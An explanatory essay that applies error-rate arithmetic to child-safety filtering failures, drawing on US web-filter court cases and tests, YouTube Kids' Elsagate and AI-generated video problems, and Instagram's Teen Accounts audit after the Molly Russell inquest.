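# Why child-safety filtering failures recur across successive consumer technologies

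## What a child-safety filter does and why it makes errors

A child-safety filter is any mechanism, automated or human, meant to keep unsuitable material from reaching a child. Since 2015, companies have built such filters into video apps, social feeds, voice assistants, connected toys and chatbots, and products of every one of these kinds have publicly failed by giving children the sort of material the filters were meant to stop. YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children, is the first entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms from deployed AI systems. It is surprising that such visible failures recur across such different products from wealthy companies. The companies' behavior explains part of this. Another part is an arithmetic problem that even a very careful company would face, and that US schools and libraries had already run into by 2002.

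### Where a filter can act

A company can intervene at four points to keep unsuitable material from a child. First, staff or software decide what the product's catalogue contains. Second, a recommender system (software that chooses what to show a user next by predicting what they will watch or click) can rank doubtful items lower without removing them, and any one child never sees most of a large catalogue. Third, the product can check an individual output, such as a search result, a spoken answer or a chatbot's reply, just before delivering it. Fourth, the company can control who uses the product, with an age limit or a separate kids' mode.

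These controls are not always interchangeable. A chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text, generates each reply after the child asks, so there is no stored set of replies to inspect beforehand. In its 2002 report, *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, a committee of the US National Research Council described an early form of this problem in chat rooms and instant messages. In its example, a child and an online friend exchange sports trivia, homework talk and sexually explicit material through one channel. A list of bad sites cannot separate the explicit material from the rest. The committee thought only software that recognised content in real time had a chance of doing so, but such software was then uncommon and hard to build well.

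Controls on the user also have drawbacks, which the National Academies committee examined. A form that asks for an age is easy for an honest adult to complete, but a teenager soon learns what to type, even though some forms of the time allowed only one attempt per computer. Asking for a credit card number is more reliable, although some minors have cards and others borrow a parent's. The most reliable method is to check public records and then mail a credential to the address on file, but the customer has to wait for it to arrive. More reliable checks are thus less convenient, and a company that wants new users notices the inconvenience before the benefit.

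Wherever a filter runs, it needs a default for material that nobody has judged yet. An allowlist blocks such material until someone approves it, while a blocklist admits it until someone identifies it as bad. In a 2002 ruling on filters in public libraries, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania described an extreme example of each. A blocklist containing one pornographic site, rechecked daily, would never block anything harmless, but it would let through nearly all the pornography on the web. A filter that allowed only the Sesame Street site would let through no pornography, but it would block millions of harmless sites.

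Some small internet providers for children let subscribers open only pages that staff had reviewed. The National Academies committee judged that these services gave the greatest protection of anything on the market, but they had only thousands or tens of thousands of subscribers. Most buyers wanted the whole web without the unsuitable pages. That required a blocklist, and the web was too large for reviewers to cover. The Pennsylvania court put it at about two billion pages, with 1.5 million more added every day. The filter companies in the case each employed between eight and a few dozen reviewers. One company collected 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day to sort, equal to at most 2% of the number added.

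Reviewers coped by judging whole sites from their home pages. N2H2's filter, Bess, classified every page of the news magazine Salon.com under "Sex, Profanity" because the magazine ran a regular column on sexual matters. The companies seldom rechecked a site after classifying it, so a page could change completely and keep its old label. Allowlists have the same problem if the reviewer approves a source rather than individual items, because the child can see whatever the source publishes next before anyone reviews it.

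### Missed items and overblocking

A missed item, or false negative, occurs when the filter lets unsuitable material through. Overblocking, or a false positive, occurs when it blocks suitable material, for example when a search for "beaver dams" returns nothing because "beaver" is also sexual slang. A disagreement about policy is neither kind of error. If a school decides to block information about drugs and a student writing an essay on marijuana can't open the pages, the filter has worked as the school intended. Errors can be hard to distinguish from policy disagreements in practice because, as the National Academies committee observed, people from different parts of the American public would disagree strongly about what is inappropriate for a child.

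Most automated filters contain a classifier, a program that scores each item by how likely it is to be unsuitable. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it. Errors occur because, in practice, some harmless items score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. The word "breast", for example, appears on pages about cancer and on pornographic pages. Image software from around 2002 sometimes misclassified photographs of the California desert or of apple pies as pictures of naked people. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful items but also more harmless ones, while raising it blocks fewer of both.

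Making a given classifier more or less strict reduces one type of error and increases the other. The National Academies committee said this trade-off always holds, which is too strong for filters in general. The committee itself allowed that combining methods with different weaknesses (text, images, the address of the page) could reduce total error. Later tests also showed that one filter can make fewer errors of both types than another. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes these tests, which were designed for the US Justice Department and used web pages from 2005 and 2006. On pages from Google's index, SafeEyes missed 16.2% of the adult pages and wrongly blocked 3.3% of the clean ones, while Microsoft's MSN filter, on its Teen setting, missed 17.7% and wrongly blocked 21.9%. A company can therefore reduce missed items by making its classifier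 stricter, which costs nothing up front but blocks more clean material, or by building a better classifier, which takes time and money.

### What small error rates do at scale

Suppose children send a product 100 million requests a day, and 0.1% of those would produce an unsuitable reply. Suppose also that the filter catches 99% of the unsuitable replies and wrongly stops only 1% of the rest, which is very good by the standards of the tests above.

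| | Filter stops | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable replies | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Suitable replies | 999,000 | 98,901,000 | 99,900,000 |
| Total | 1,098,000 | 98,902,000 | 100,000,000 |

The filter stops 99% of unsuitable replies and 1% of harmless ones. Each day, it lets 1,000 unsuitable replies reach children and stops 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of the replies it stops are unsuitable, because unsuitable replies are so rare that 1% of the harmless replies far outnumber 99% of the unsuitable ones. For half of the stopped replies to be unsuitable, the filter would have to stop only about 0.1% of the harmless ones, a tenfold improvement, while still catching 99% of the unsuitable ones.

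Real filters did worse. In Stark's tests, the strictest one, AOL's Mature Teen setting, caught about 91% of adult pages in the Google and MSN indexes. Adult pages made up 1.1% of those indexes, and the filter blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page it blocked. Among results from a week of ordinary searches, where 1.7% of pages were adult, the ratio fell to about 7.6 to one. Among results for the most popular searches, where 14.1% were adult, it was roughly one to one. The same filter on the same setting can therefore seem far too strict or reasonable, depending on where the tester gets the pages.

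A filter's reported miss rate also depends on what the tester divides by. At the Pennsylvania trial, the government's expert, Cory Finnell, took 159 sites that a library's filter had let through, found one that it should have stopped, and reported that the filter missed 0.6%. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did not credit the figure. The usual method is to divide the missed items by all the items the filter should have stopped. The court illustrated the difference with an example of 1,010 sites, ten of them pornographic, and a filter that misses two of the ten. The miss rate is 20% by the usual method and 0.2% by Finnell's. For the filter in the table above, it is 1% by the usual method and about 0.001% by Finnell's. A company could truthfully publish either figure, but only the usual method measures how often the filter fails when it meets unsuitable material,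 which is what a parent needs to know.

The figures so far count replies across all children, but failures also accumulate for each child. If each reply has a chance p of being a failure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, a child who receives 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 40 replies a day, a child reaches 1,000 in 25 days. To reduce the chance over 1,000 replies to 1%, the company would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

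The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful. Failures may cluster on children who keep returning to a subject the filter handles badly, in which case fewer than 63% of children see a failure, and those who do see many. The failure rate may also rise as a conversation gets longer, as OpenAI has acknowledged happens with ChatGPT.

The same formula helps explain why a product can pass its maker's tests and then fail in public. A tester who tries 100 requests against a filter with a 0.1% failure rate will see no failures about nine times in ten. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs around 3,000 requests in a row without a failure. After launch, the public makes that many requests almost immediately, and a single parent can record a failure and report it.

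### What the early web filters had already shown

The US Congress first targeted the people who published material considered unsuitable for children. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime knowingly to send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material to them online. In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down those provisions because they suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to send and receive, and the government had not shown that less restrictive methods would be ineffective. The main alternative was filtering software used by parents. The Court was relying partly on a forecast, since the trial court had found that a reasonably effective product would "soon be widely available".

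Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, or COPA, which required commercial pornographers to screen visitors by age and accepted a credit card number as proof. In 2004 the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order blocking the law's enforcement, as Corn-Revere recounts in *Ashcroft v. ACLU II*. Justice Kennedy acknowledged in the majority opinion, in a passage reproduced by the library news site LISNews, that filters may block some harmless material and miss some that is harmful. But the government had to prove that filters worked less well than the law, and it had not done so. The case went back to the lower courts, and the Justice Department commissioned Stark's tests for those proceedings.

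The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, required schools and libraries that received federal funding to block obscenity, child pornography and material "harmful to minors", a standard that PBS (2002) described as one for local communities to set. A federal court in Pennsylvania struck down the library half of the law in 2002, largely because any filter that blocked enough pornography also blocked a substantial amount of lawful speech. The Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 2003, in *United States v. American Library Association*.

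The Henry J. Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health charity, paid for a test of how much health information the filters kept from teenagers. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), imitated a teenager using a search engine. They ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography, and sorted the results by hand into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and a remainder. They then tried to open them through seven filtering products at different settings.

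| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked (average) | Health sites blocked (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Changing the filters from the moderate to the most restrictive setting blocked about five more of the 516 pornographic sites, but also about 470 more of the 2,467 health sites. The choice of setting mattered more than the choice of product. Even at the least restrictive setting, the filters blocked around 10% of the health sites returned by certain searches related to sex, such as "condoms" or "gay", which was higher than the average across all health sites.

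KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), concluded that filters could block pornography without much harm to health research if they were not set to the maximum. N2H2, whose filter had done best at blocking pornography, announced a major victory for filtering. But InternetNews reported in *Study* that only one of the 20 school and library systems the researchers surveyed had chosen the least restrictive setting.

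The National Academies committee thought vendors had more reason to block a doubtful page than to let it through, which is plausible given why their customers wanted filters. In virtually every school the committee's members visited, staff said they had installed filters mainly to avoid controversy or liability. Angry parents complain to the school board when a filter misses something, but a student who cannot open a page about contraception probably tells no one. One public library system put filters on only 10 to 20% of its internet terminals and made no special effort to steer children to them. It could then tell the town that it provided filtered access, which seems to have satisfied the town's government. The committee still thought filters were useful. *Youth, Pornography, and the Internet*, a later article by the committee's editors in Issues in Science and Technology, summarized its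 main recommendation as teaching children to use the internet responsibly, a strategy the public debate had largely ignored.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, is a federal law easily confused with COPA because of its initials. It governs the personal information that commercial websites, apps and connected toys collect from children under 13, and requires their operators to notify parents and, with limited exceptions, get their consent. The Federal Trade Commission staff's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide* explains that COPPA does not govern what children see. The law also does not require a general-audience service to ask how old a visitor is.

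The same FTC staff suggest that parents who are worried about content consider a filtering program. More than two decades after the Kaiser test, such programs still often fail to block obscene material and can still keep children from medical information, according to *Parents’ Survey* (Tutor, 2025), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

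## YouTube Kids: disturbing videos in an app made for children

YouTube launched YouTube Kids on February 23, 2015, as an app for families who did not want children using the main site alone. Polygon's *YouTube Kids has been a problem since 2015* (2017) recounts that the company told parents in its announcement they could "rest a little easier" because it had narrowed the app's videos to ones suitable for children. Software had done most of this filtering, and no person had approved every video. Within three months, advocates had found explicit sexual language and jokes about pedophilia in the app.

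### How YouTube filled the app

The AI Incident Database's *Google’s YouTube Kids App Presents Inappropriate Content*, the entry for Incident 1, quotes a press description of how the app selected videos. Algorithms first picked out videos that looked suitable for children. Human moderators then reviewed videos on the main site that volunteers had flagged, along with questionable ones in which software had recognised a well-known children's character. By default, the app also admitted videos that nobody had reviewed, as long as the algorithms passed them and no one had objected, so its filter was a classifier backed by a blocklist.

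The blocklist depended heavily on people reporting what they saw. A YouTube representative told Polygon that the company relied on flags from parents, although its machine learning was improving daily. This is a weak safeguard in an app for preschoolers, because the viewer is often three years old and the parent may be using the app to get something else done. Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, adds that employees have to inspect the reported videos by hand, which does not scale to a platform of YouTube's size.

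From the start, parents could turn off search, which left only the videos on the home screen. Otherwise a child could search, and a recommender system suggested what to watch next. On YouTube, the "up next" video played automatically if the viewer chose nothing, and many views of disturbing videos came from such suggestions.

YouTube cited scale in its defence. Users were uploading 400 hours of video to the main site every minute, or 576,000 hours a day. Watching it all at normal speed would take 72,000 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. But a children's app does not need all of it. Five reviewers could watch 10,000 hours of video in about a year, and a child who watched three hours a day would need nine years to finish them. Josh Golin, who directed the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, made essentially this argument to Polygon, saying that children "don't need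 20,000 videos of eggs on one app."

The argument seems right about safety, but a small catalogue leaves out minor creators, less common languages and unusual interests, and someone has to choose what goes in it. The fully reviewed internet services that the National Academies committee admired in 2002 had attracted few subscribers. YouTube sold advertising in the app, which gave it a commercial reason to offer more videos. It declined to tell Polygon whether it would move to a smaller, curated catalogue.

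### Complaints and changes, 2015 to 2018

On May 19, 2015, the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood (now Fairplay) complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about videos that it and its allies had found in the app. These included a profanity-filled parody of the gangster film *Casino* with Bert and Ernie from Sesame Street, adult discussions of family violence and child suicide, and videos that modelled playing with lit matches. The app's recommendations also seemed to follow its search history. After the advocates searched for unsuitable material, the app began to suggest videos about wine tasting. A preschooler would be unlikely to make the same searches, so this example is weak evidence about ordinary use, but it shows that the catalogue contained such videos and that the app would recommend them.

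YouTube replied that it had consulted child advocacy groups while building the app and was open to feedback. According to Golin, YouTube took down every video named in the complaint, but others remained, and the advocates kept reporting them one by one. The company's publicity for the app in 2016 covered other topics, such as its arrival on Apple TV.

The next wave of videos became known as "Elsagate", after Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. It grew out of a popular and mostly acceptable genre. In June 2016 the third most popular channel on YouTube was Webs & Tiaras, where adults dressed as superheroes and princesses acted out short scenes. Imitators copied the format and added sexual or violent material. One called itself "Webs & Tiaras — Toy Monster". Other videos were animated, including a fake episode of the cartoon *Paw Patrol* titled "Babies Pretend to Die Suicide".

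Parents had been trading warnings on Facebook and Reddit for some time before a New York Times report and an essay on Medium brought the videos to a much wider public in November 2017. Malik Ducard, YouTube's head of family content, called them "the extreme needle in the haystack". YouTube told Polygon that only 0.005% of the content on YouTube Kids was disturbing and against its policies. Golin spoke of "millions and millions" of videos on the app, and if it held ten million, 0.005% would be 500. The figure can include only videos that YouTube had recognised as bad. It is also a poor guide to exposure, because it counts a video that nobody watches the same as one that the recommender shows to a million children.

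This time YouTube changed more. It said it would expand its moderation workforce to more than 10,000 people in 2018, use their decisions to train its classifiers, and stop more channels from earning advertising money. It also tightened its rules on the main site so that videos restricted to adults there would not appear in the app. Golin thought the company had acted because advertisers were worried. The timing is consistent with that explanation, since big advertisers had already left YouTube that year after finding their ads attached to hateful videos. But the press coverage and the pressure from advertisers came at the same time, so it is hard to tell which led YouTube to act.

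Reports continued after the changes. In early 2018 journalists found a burning aeroplane from *Paw Patrol* in the app, and Business Insider found that children could watch videos by David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist. Unlike the Elsagate videos, Icke's did not imitate children's programmes, and they were unsuitable because their claims were false. A classifier for sex, gore or swearing may detect nothing in a long talk by a man in ordinary clothes.

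In April 2018 YouTube announced new controls that let parents limit a child to collections that YouTube and outside partners had put together. Later that year, parents could also approve individual videos and channels. These were the first real allowlists in the app, but they were optional, and a family that left the settings alone still got a catalogue that software had selected. The AI Incident Database lists the whole sequence of events, from a 2015 petition to the articles of 2018, as a single incident with 14 reports.

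### Why the videos passed the filter

The uploaders made their videos resemble good children's videos in every feature that software could easily check. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) examined these features in detail. The figures here come from the preprint; a social media research conference published the paper in 2020. Among the videos the researchers gathered, partly from Reddit forums about Elsagate, 78.6% of those with "peppa" in the title (usually for the cartoon Peppa Pig) were disturbing, as were 62.5% of those with "elsa". The percentages are high because the researchers searched in places where disturbing videos were likely to turn up. Most videos about Peppa Pig on YouTube as a whole are presumably harmless.

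A filter therefore can't block the names without blocking the real cartoons. Tags, the keywords uploaders add to help a video appear in searches, had the same problem, because disturbing and suitable videos shared the popular ones. Their thumbnails also showed similar cartoon characters. Some disturbing videos were in YouTube's Education category, most of them nursery rhymes or Peppa Pig imitations.

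Viewers' reactions were no help either, since disturbing videos had a higher proportion of likes than suitable ones. Papadamou and colleagues took this as a sign that uploaders were manipulating the numbers. They may be right, but toddlers do not usually press the like button, and teenagers who found the videos funny could also have produced the pattern.

The motive was probably money. YouTube shares advertising income with uploaders, so a video that keeps a toddler watching can earn money regardless of its quality. Phil Ranta, a spokesperson for Webs & Tiaras, said in 2016 that people had seen others making millions of dollars a year from the genre and would "try almost everything", including making it "sexier, or crazier". This is a competitor's guess about the imitators, and nobody seems to have established what most of them earned. A profit motive would explain why deleting individual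 videos achieved so little, since an uploader who lost one could post another that afternoon.

### How often children might meet one

Papadamou and colleagues also made the first large attempt to measure the problem. They collected 12,097 videos from searches, Reddit forums, lists of popular videos and a random sample, then followed YouTube's recommendations from these to about 845,000 more. Two of the researchers and 76 students labelled a subset, with three people judging each video. They labelled a video "disturbing" if it was aimed at children aged one to five but would deserve at least a PG rating, the US film label that advises parental guidance. This category included pornography, but also scary insects and injections. They used "restricted" for adult material that was not aimed at toddlers.

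The researchers ended up with 4,797 labelled videos: 1,513 suitable, 929 disturbing, 419 restricted and 1,936 irrelevant to toddlers but otherwise acceptable. The labellers' agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.60, which the researchers call moderate. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers calculated the score before dropping the 4% of videos on which all three labellers disagreed. Filtering is difficult partly because adults who inspect the same cartoon do not always agree on whether it is fit for a toddler.

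The team next trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, thumbnail and statistics, but not its footage. With all four labels, it was right only 64% of the time. When the researchers merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", accuracy rose to 84.3%, but a program that approved every video would have scored 71.9%, the share of labelled videos that were appropriate.

They ran this classifier over the whole collection. It marked as inappropriate 1.1% of the 233,337 Elsagate-related videos and 0.5% of the 154,957 other child-related ones. Then they simulated a toddler browsing YouTube. The program searched for a children's term, picked one of the top ten results at random, and followed ten random recommendations, repeating this 100 times for each term. When the search terms came from the Elsagate forums, with any rude words removed, 3.5% of the runs reached at least one inappropriate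 video. For other children's terms, such as "learn colors for kids", 1.3% did.

According to the paper's abstract, young children are "likely" to encounter disturbing videos. That is a strong word for a 3.5% risk, but it is more defensible over repeated sessions. If each session carries an independent 3.5% risk, a child who has one session a day passes a 50% chance of at least one encounter on the twentieth day. At 1.3%, the chance after 20 days is 23%.

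The 3.5% may also be much too low. The researchers checked the classifier's decisions during the walks and found that 84.6% of the 338 videos it had flagged, or about 286, were disturbing. They also sampled 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed and found that 1.6%, about five, were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier passed about 2,800 disturbing videos, probably around ten for each one it caught, though the researchers present the error as small. Five videos are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be as low as 0.5%, but even then the misses would outnumber the catches by about three to one. At 1.6% per video, and again assuming independence, the chance of meeting at least one disturbing video in ten is about 15%. Some of the walks began with searches like "spiderman kiss elsa", which would push this estimate up, and the definition of disturbing was broad. Still,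 the study is better evidence that disturbing videos were present and easy to reach than that a toddler's risk was 3.5%.

In the simulation, most of the inappropriate videos turned up early, often at the first step, and fewer appeared later. This only partly supports a popular account of Elsagate, in which the recommender leads a child step by step from innocent videos to worse ones. Inappropriate videos did cluster a little. Among the Elsagate-related videos, about 3.3% of the recommendations from an inappropriate video led to another that the classifier considered inappropriate, compared with 0.6% from an appropriate one.

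All of this concerns the main YouTube site, because YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids automatically. Papadamou and colleagues suggest that the difference is small, because they believed YouTube excluded only age-restricted videos from the app unless a parent chose otherwise. That is hard to reconcile with press descriptions of a separate algorithm that selected children's videos. If the algorithm worked at all, children in the app faced a lower risk than the simulated toddler, but nobody outside the company could measure how much lower.

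### What YouTube removed

By May 10, 2019, 20.5% of the hand-labelled disturbing videos had gone offline. This includes videos that their uploaders had deleted, so YouTube itself removed a smaller share. The disturbing videos had been uploaded an average of 942 days earlier, so the company had had time to find them.

In *YouTubers Not madeForKids*, Gkolemi, Markatos and colleagues (2022) revisited the same videos in mid-2021 and this time also looked at the channels.

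| Gone from YouTube | Suitable | Disturbing |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, May 2019 (Papadamou and colleagues) | 9.65% | 20.5% |
| Videos, mid-2021 (Gkolemi and colleagues) | 0.5% | 41% |
| Channels, mid-2021 (Gkolemi and colleagues) | 14% | 29% |

The figures in the column for suitable videos are inconsistent, since nearly a tenth of these videos can't have disappeared by 2019 and then come back. The two teams must have counted differently, so the apparent doubling of removals among disturbing videos is also uncertain. It is more certain that about 59% of the disturbing videos were still up in 2021, roughly four years after Elsagate became a scandal.

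Gkolemi and colleagues found that YouTube had terminated 28.5% of the channels behind these videos. (Their abstract implies a much higher figure, which does not match their data.) YouTube's notices on the missing channels most often cited spam, deceptive practices and misleading content, so some uploaders may have lost their channels for how they promoted their videos rather than for what they showed to children.

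The same researchers tested whether YouTube could spot such channels earlier. Their best model used only information available when someone creates a channel, such as its description, keywords and country, and had an AUC of 0.869. This means it would rate a random disturbing channel as more suspicious than a random suitable one about 87% of the time. That would be useful for deciding which new channels a person should review first, but not good enough for automatic bans, since suitable channels vastly outnumber disturbing ones on YouTube.

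### The 2019 settlement

In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle a case that the FTC and New York's attorney general had brought under COPPA, the children's data law. The FTC received $136 million, then its largest COPPA penalty, and New York received $34 million. The FTC and New York alleged that YouTube had tracked viewers of children's channels without parental consent and used the data to target advertising. The companies had to create a system for channel owners to identify videos directed at children, tell those owners that COPPA might apply to them, and get parental consent before collecting children's data.

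YouTube introduced the resulting label, "made for kids", in November 2019. Channel owners apply it to a video or a whole channel, and YouTube's software can correct their choice. Once the label is on, YouTube switches off personalised advertising, comments, notifications and several other features.

Under the settlement, whether a video is made for children depends on its audience, regardless of whether it is good for them. If a cartoon in which Elsa tortures Spider-Man is aimed at three-year-olds, its uploader complies by labelling it as made for kids. Gkolemi and colleagues found that most of the videos they checked carried the label, including the disturbing ones. They suggest that some uploaders wanted YouTube's software to recommend the videos to children.

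The label was somewhat better at separating whole channels. About 25% of the suitable channels had declared everything they posted to be for children, compared with 3% of the disturbing ones. Owners of disturbing channels may have wanted to avoid scrutiny, or they may not have been making videos for children.

The settlement may have helped indirectly, because videos for young children earn less without personalised advertising, which usually pays more than other kinds. But careful producers lost that income as much as careless ones did, and they have higher costs. The settlement could even have favoured whoever could make children's videos most cheaply.

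### Present settings and AI-generated videos

Parents setting up YouTube Kids now choose one of three age bands (Preschool for ages four and under, Younger for five to eight, Older for nine to twelve) or approve content themselves. If they approve it themselves, the child can't search and sees only what they have picked. YouTube tells parents on its help pages that it has not manually reviewed every video and asks them to block or report anything it missed. Most users therefore still get the basic design of 2015, with better classifiers and more reviewers, while parents who have the time can build an allowlist instead.

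Generative AI has since removed most of the cost of making a children's video. The Elsagate imitators needed actors and costumes, or an animator, but software can now write the script, draw the pictures, sing the song and upload the video. *AI垃圾视频泛滥影响儿童对真实世界认知* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, cites a report in the Spanish newspaper El País about a YouTube channel on road safety for children. Its owner created the channel in April 2025 and uploaded more than 4,000 videos in about a year, or roughly ten a day. In one, two children cross a road, and one turns into a balloon and floats away.

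The New York Times' *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed* (2026) reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children and found that the algorithm was recommending bizarre AI-generated clips from channels that claimed to teach toddlers about animals and the alphabet. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. At a Brookings (2026) event in July, a researcher whose laboratory collects links to the videos that toddlers watch said that cheap computer cartoons had always been rather vacuous, but some had now become nonsensical.

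In April 2026, 135 organisations and 102 experts sent YouTube and Google a letter about these videos. Fairplay organised the letter, and its press release, *YouTube* (2026), cites reports that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows such as "Cocomelon" contained AI-generated content. The figure does not show how many of the videos were bad. Among other things, the letter asked YouTube to bar AI-generated content from YouTube Kids, stop recommending it to anyone under 18, and give parents a switch to turn it off.

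YouTube spokesperson Boot Bullwinkle told Levine, in *Google faces calls to prohibit AI videos for kids on YouTube*, that YouTube Kids limits AI-generated content to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents can block channels. If YouTube enforces the limit, it has made the change Golin wanted in 2017, from a blocklist to an allowlist, but only for AI-generated videos, and the allowlist approves channels instead of individual videos. The limit also depends on YouTube recognising which videos are AI-generated.

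Protections are looser on the main site, where many young children watch. YouTube labels videos made with its own AI tools and requires creators to disclose realistic AI content. A cartoon horse hatching from an egg is not realistic, so its maker may not have to disclose the use of AI. The letter also pointed out that toddlers can't read labels. Bullwinkle said that mass-producing low-quality videos was "not a viable business strategy on YouTube" because the company's systems penalise it, but Levine also reports that creators were sharing tutorials on how to build such a business.

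Part of this dispute is about policy rather than filter errors. Most of the AI videos that critics describe contain no sex or gore. They are confusing, false or empty, which YouTube's rules do not generally forbid. Evidence of harm is also weaker than for the 2017 material. The letter says that "there is much we don't know" about the effects on children, and its argument rests on what developmental research suggests about how young children learn. It seems plausible that a two-year-old still learning where animals come from gains nothing from the horse video, but it is unknown whether a few hundred such videos do lasting damage.

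YouTube has acted against some mass producers. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views between them, though not all were necessarily for children. People who make videos without showing their faces complain that the crackdown is penalising them too. Google has also invested $1 million in Animaj, a studio that uses AI to make children's videos for YouTube, in the hope of raising their quality. In November, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) was still offering readers workarounds in place of the switch that the letter asked for.

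## Instagram and TikTok: teenage accounts and recommended content

Instagram and TikTok let people join at 13, and teenagers mostly use the same product as adults. A small vetted catalogue like the one critics wanted for YouTube Kids would not work here, because teenagers come to see what other people have just posted. Meta, which owns Instagram, says it protects teenagers by removing posts that break its rules, hiding some permitted posts from them, and keeping a wider group of posts out of their recommendations.

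As Meta describes them, all three are judgements about single posts, which works badly for some kinds of harm. A post in which someone describes feeling worthless may break no rule, and it may comfort another reader. Seeing fifty such posts in an evening may be harmful, but a filter can judge each one correctly and still let them all through. Bullying is also hard to judge from one item. According to Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), more than 90% of the material that users reported as bullying violated no policy. In half of the most severe cases, it looked harmless or even friendly to a reviewer who did not know the background.

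### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north-west London, died in November 2017. In the six months before her death, she had engaged with more than 2,000 harmful posts on Instagram, or about eleven a day. She had also looked at similar material on Pinterest, and algorithms had recommended some of what she saw, according to Computing's *Molly Russell coroner calls for separate social media platforms*.

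On 30 September 2022, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that Molly Russell "died from an act of self-harm" while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content", The Independent reported. He thought it likely that the material had damaged her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way". English coroners use roughly that phrase as the minimum threshold for a contributing cause, so it does not mean that the posts were the main cause. An inquest also does not decide legal liability.

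A better classifier might have caught the posts that Walker described as particularly graphic. But he also said that the sites had normalised her condition, presenting a narrow view of it "without any counterbalance of normality". That problem comes from the overall selection of posts rather than from any one of them.

A recommender system can produce such a selection without anyone intending it. It shows a variety of posts, records which ones the user lingers on, and shows more like them. A depressed teenager may linger on a post because it is upsetting, but the software records only that they lingered. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a 2021 Wall Street Journal test that used more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time was central to what TikTok recommended. It also cites research finding that TikTok's feed often adapted to a user's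 interests within 200 recommendations, and that the median user watched about 90 videos a day. At that rate, a feed could narrow in two or three days. Instagram in 2017 was a different product, so this does not establish how quickly Molly Russell's feed changed.

In October 2022 Walker wrote to Meta, Pinterest, Twitter, Snapchat and the British government about preventing future deaths. He urged a review of the algorithms and suggested separate platforms for adults and children, as LBC's *Molly Russell death* (2022) reported. Meta kept one platform and added a teen mode.

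### Instagram's Teen Accounts and the 2025 test

Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and said it would enrol every teenager on Instagram automatically. The accounts are private by default and accept messages only from people the teenager follows or is connected to. They use the strictest level of Sensitive Content Control, which limits recommendations of material such as fights or advertisements for cosmetic surgery. Instagram reminds users to leave after 60 minutes of use each day, and anyone under 16 needs a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

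These settings are automatic, so they reach more families than the optional allowlist in YouTube Kids. But they depend on Meta knowing which users are teenagers, and some teenagers give an adult's date of birth.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, tested these protections in 2025 with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They published the results with Fairplay, ParentsSOS and the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity chaired by Molly Russell's father. The team tested 47 of the 53 entries on Meta's website about Instagram safety tools for teenagers, leaving out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons.

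For each tool, the testers wrote a scenario in which it should act, then ran the scenario on iPhones with fake accounts for teenagers, parents and adult strangers. They graded a tool red if it no longer existed or if they could get around it in under three minutes, including by accident. Yellow meant the tool worked but had a serious limitation, such as being off by default. Green meant it worked as Meta described.

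| Type of tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All others (by subtraction) | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) |

Nine of the red tools seemed to have disappeared, and the team counted 20 more as easy to evade. (That makes 29, and the report does not account for the thirtieth.)

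On accounts with the strictest content setting, Instagram recommended videos of people falling to their deaths, graphic sexual descriptions and posts promoting self-harm. Pressing "not interested" on videos of serious injuries did not stop Instagram from recommending more. Parents who had linked their accounts to a teenager's saw no sign that Instagram had recommended any of this.

The search protections often failed when the tester made a small spelling mistake. In some cases Meta's AI assistant identified the query as being about self-harm, while the search results on the same screen suggested accounts devoted to it. Meta therefore had software that could identify these queries but had not used it in the search filter. Rare errors add up to many missed items at large scale, but they do not explain this failure.

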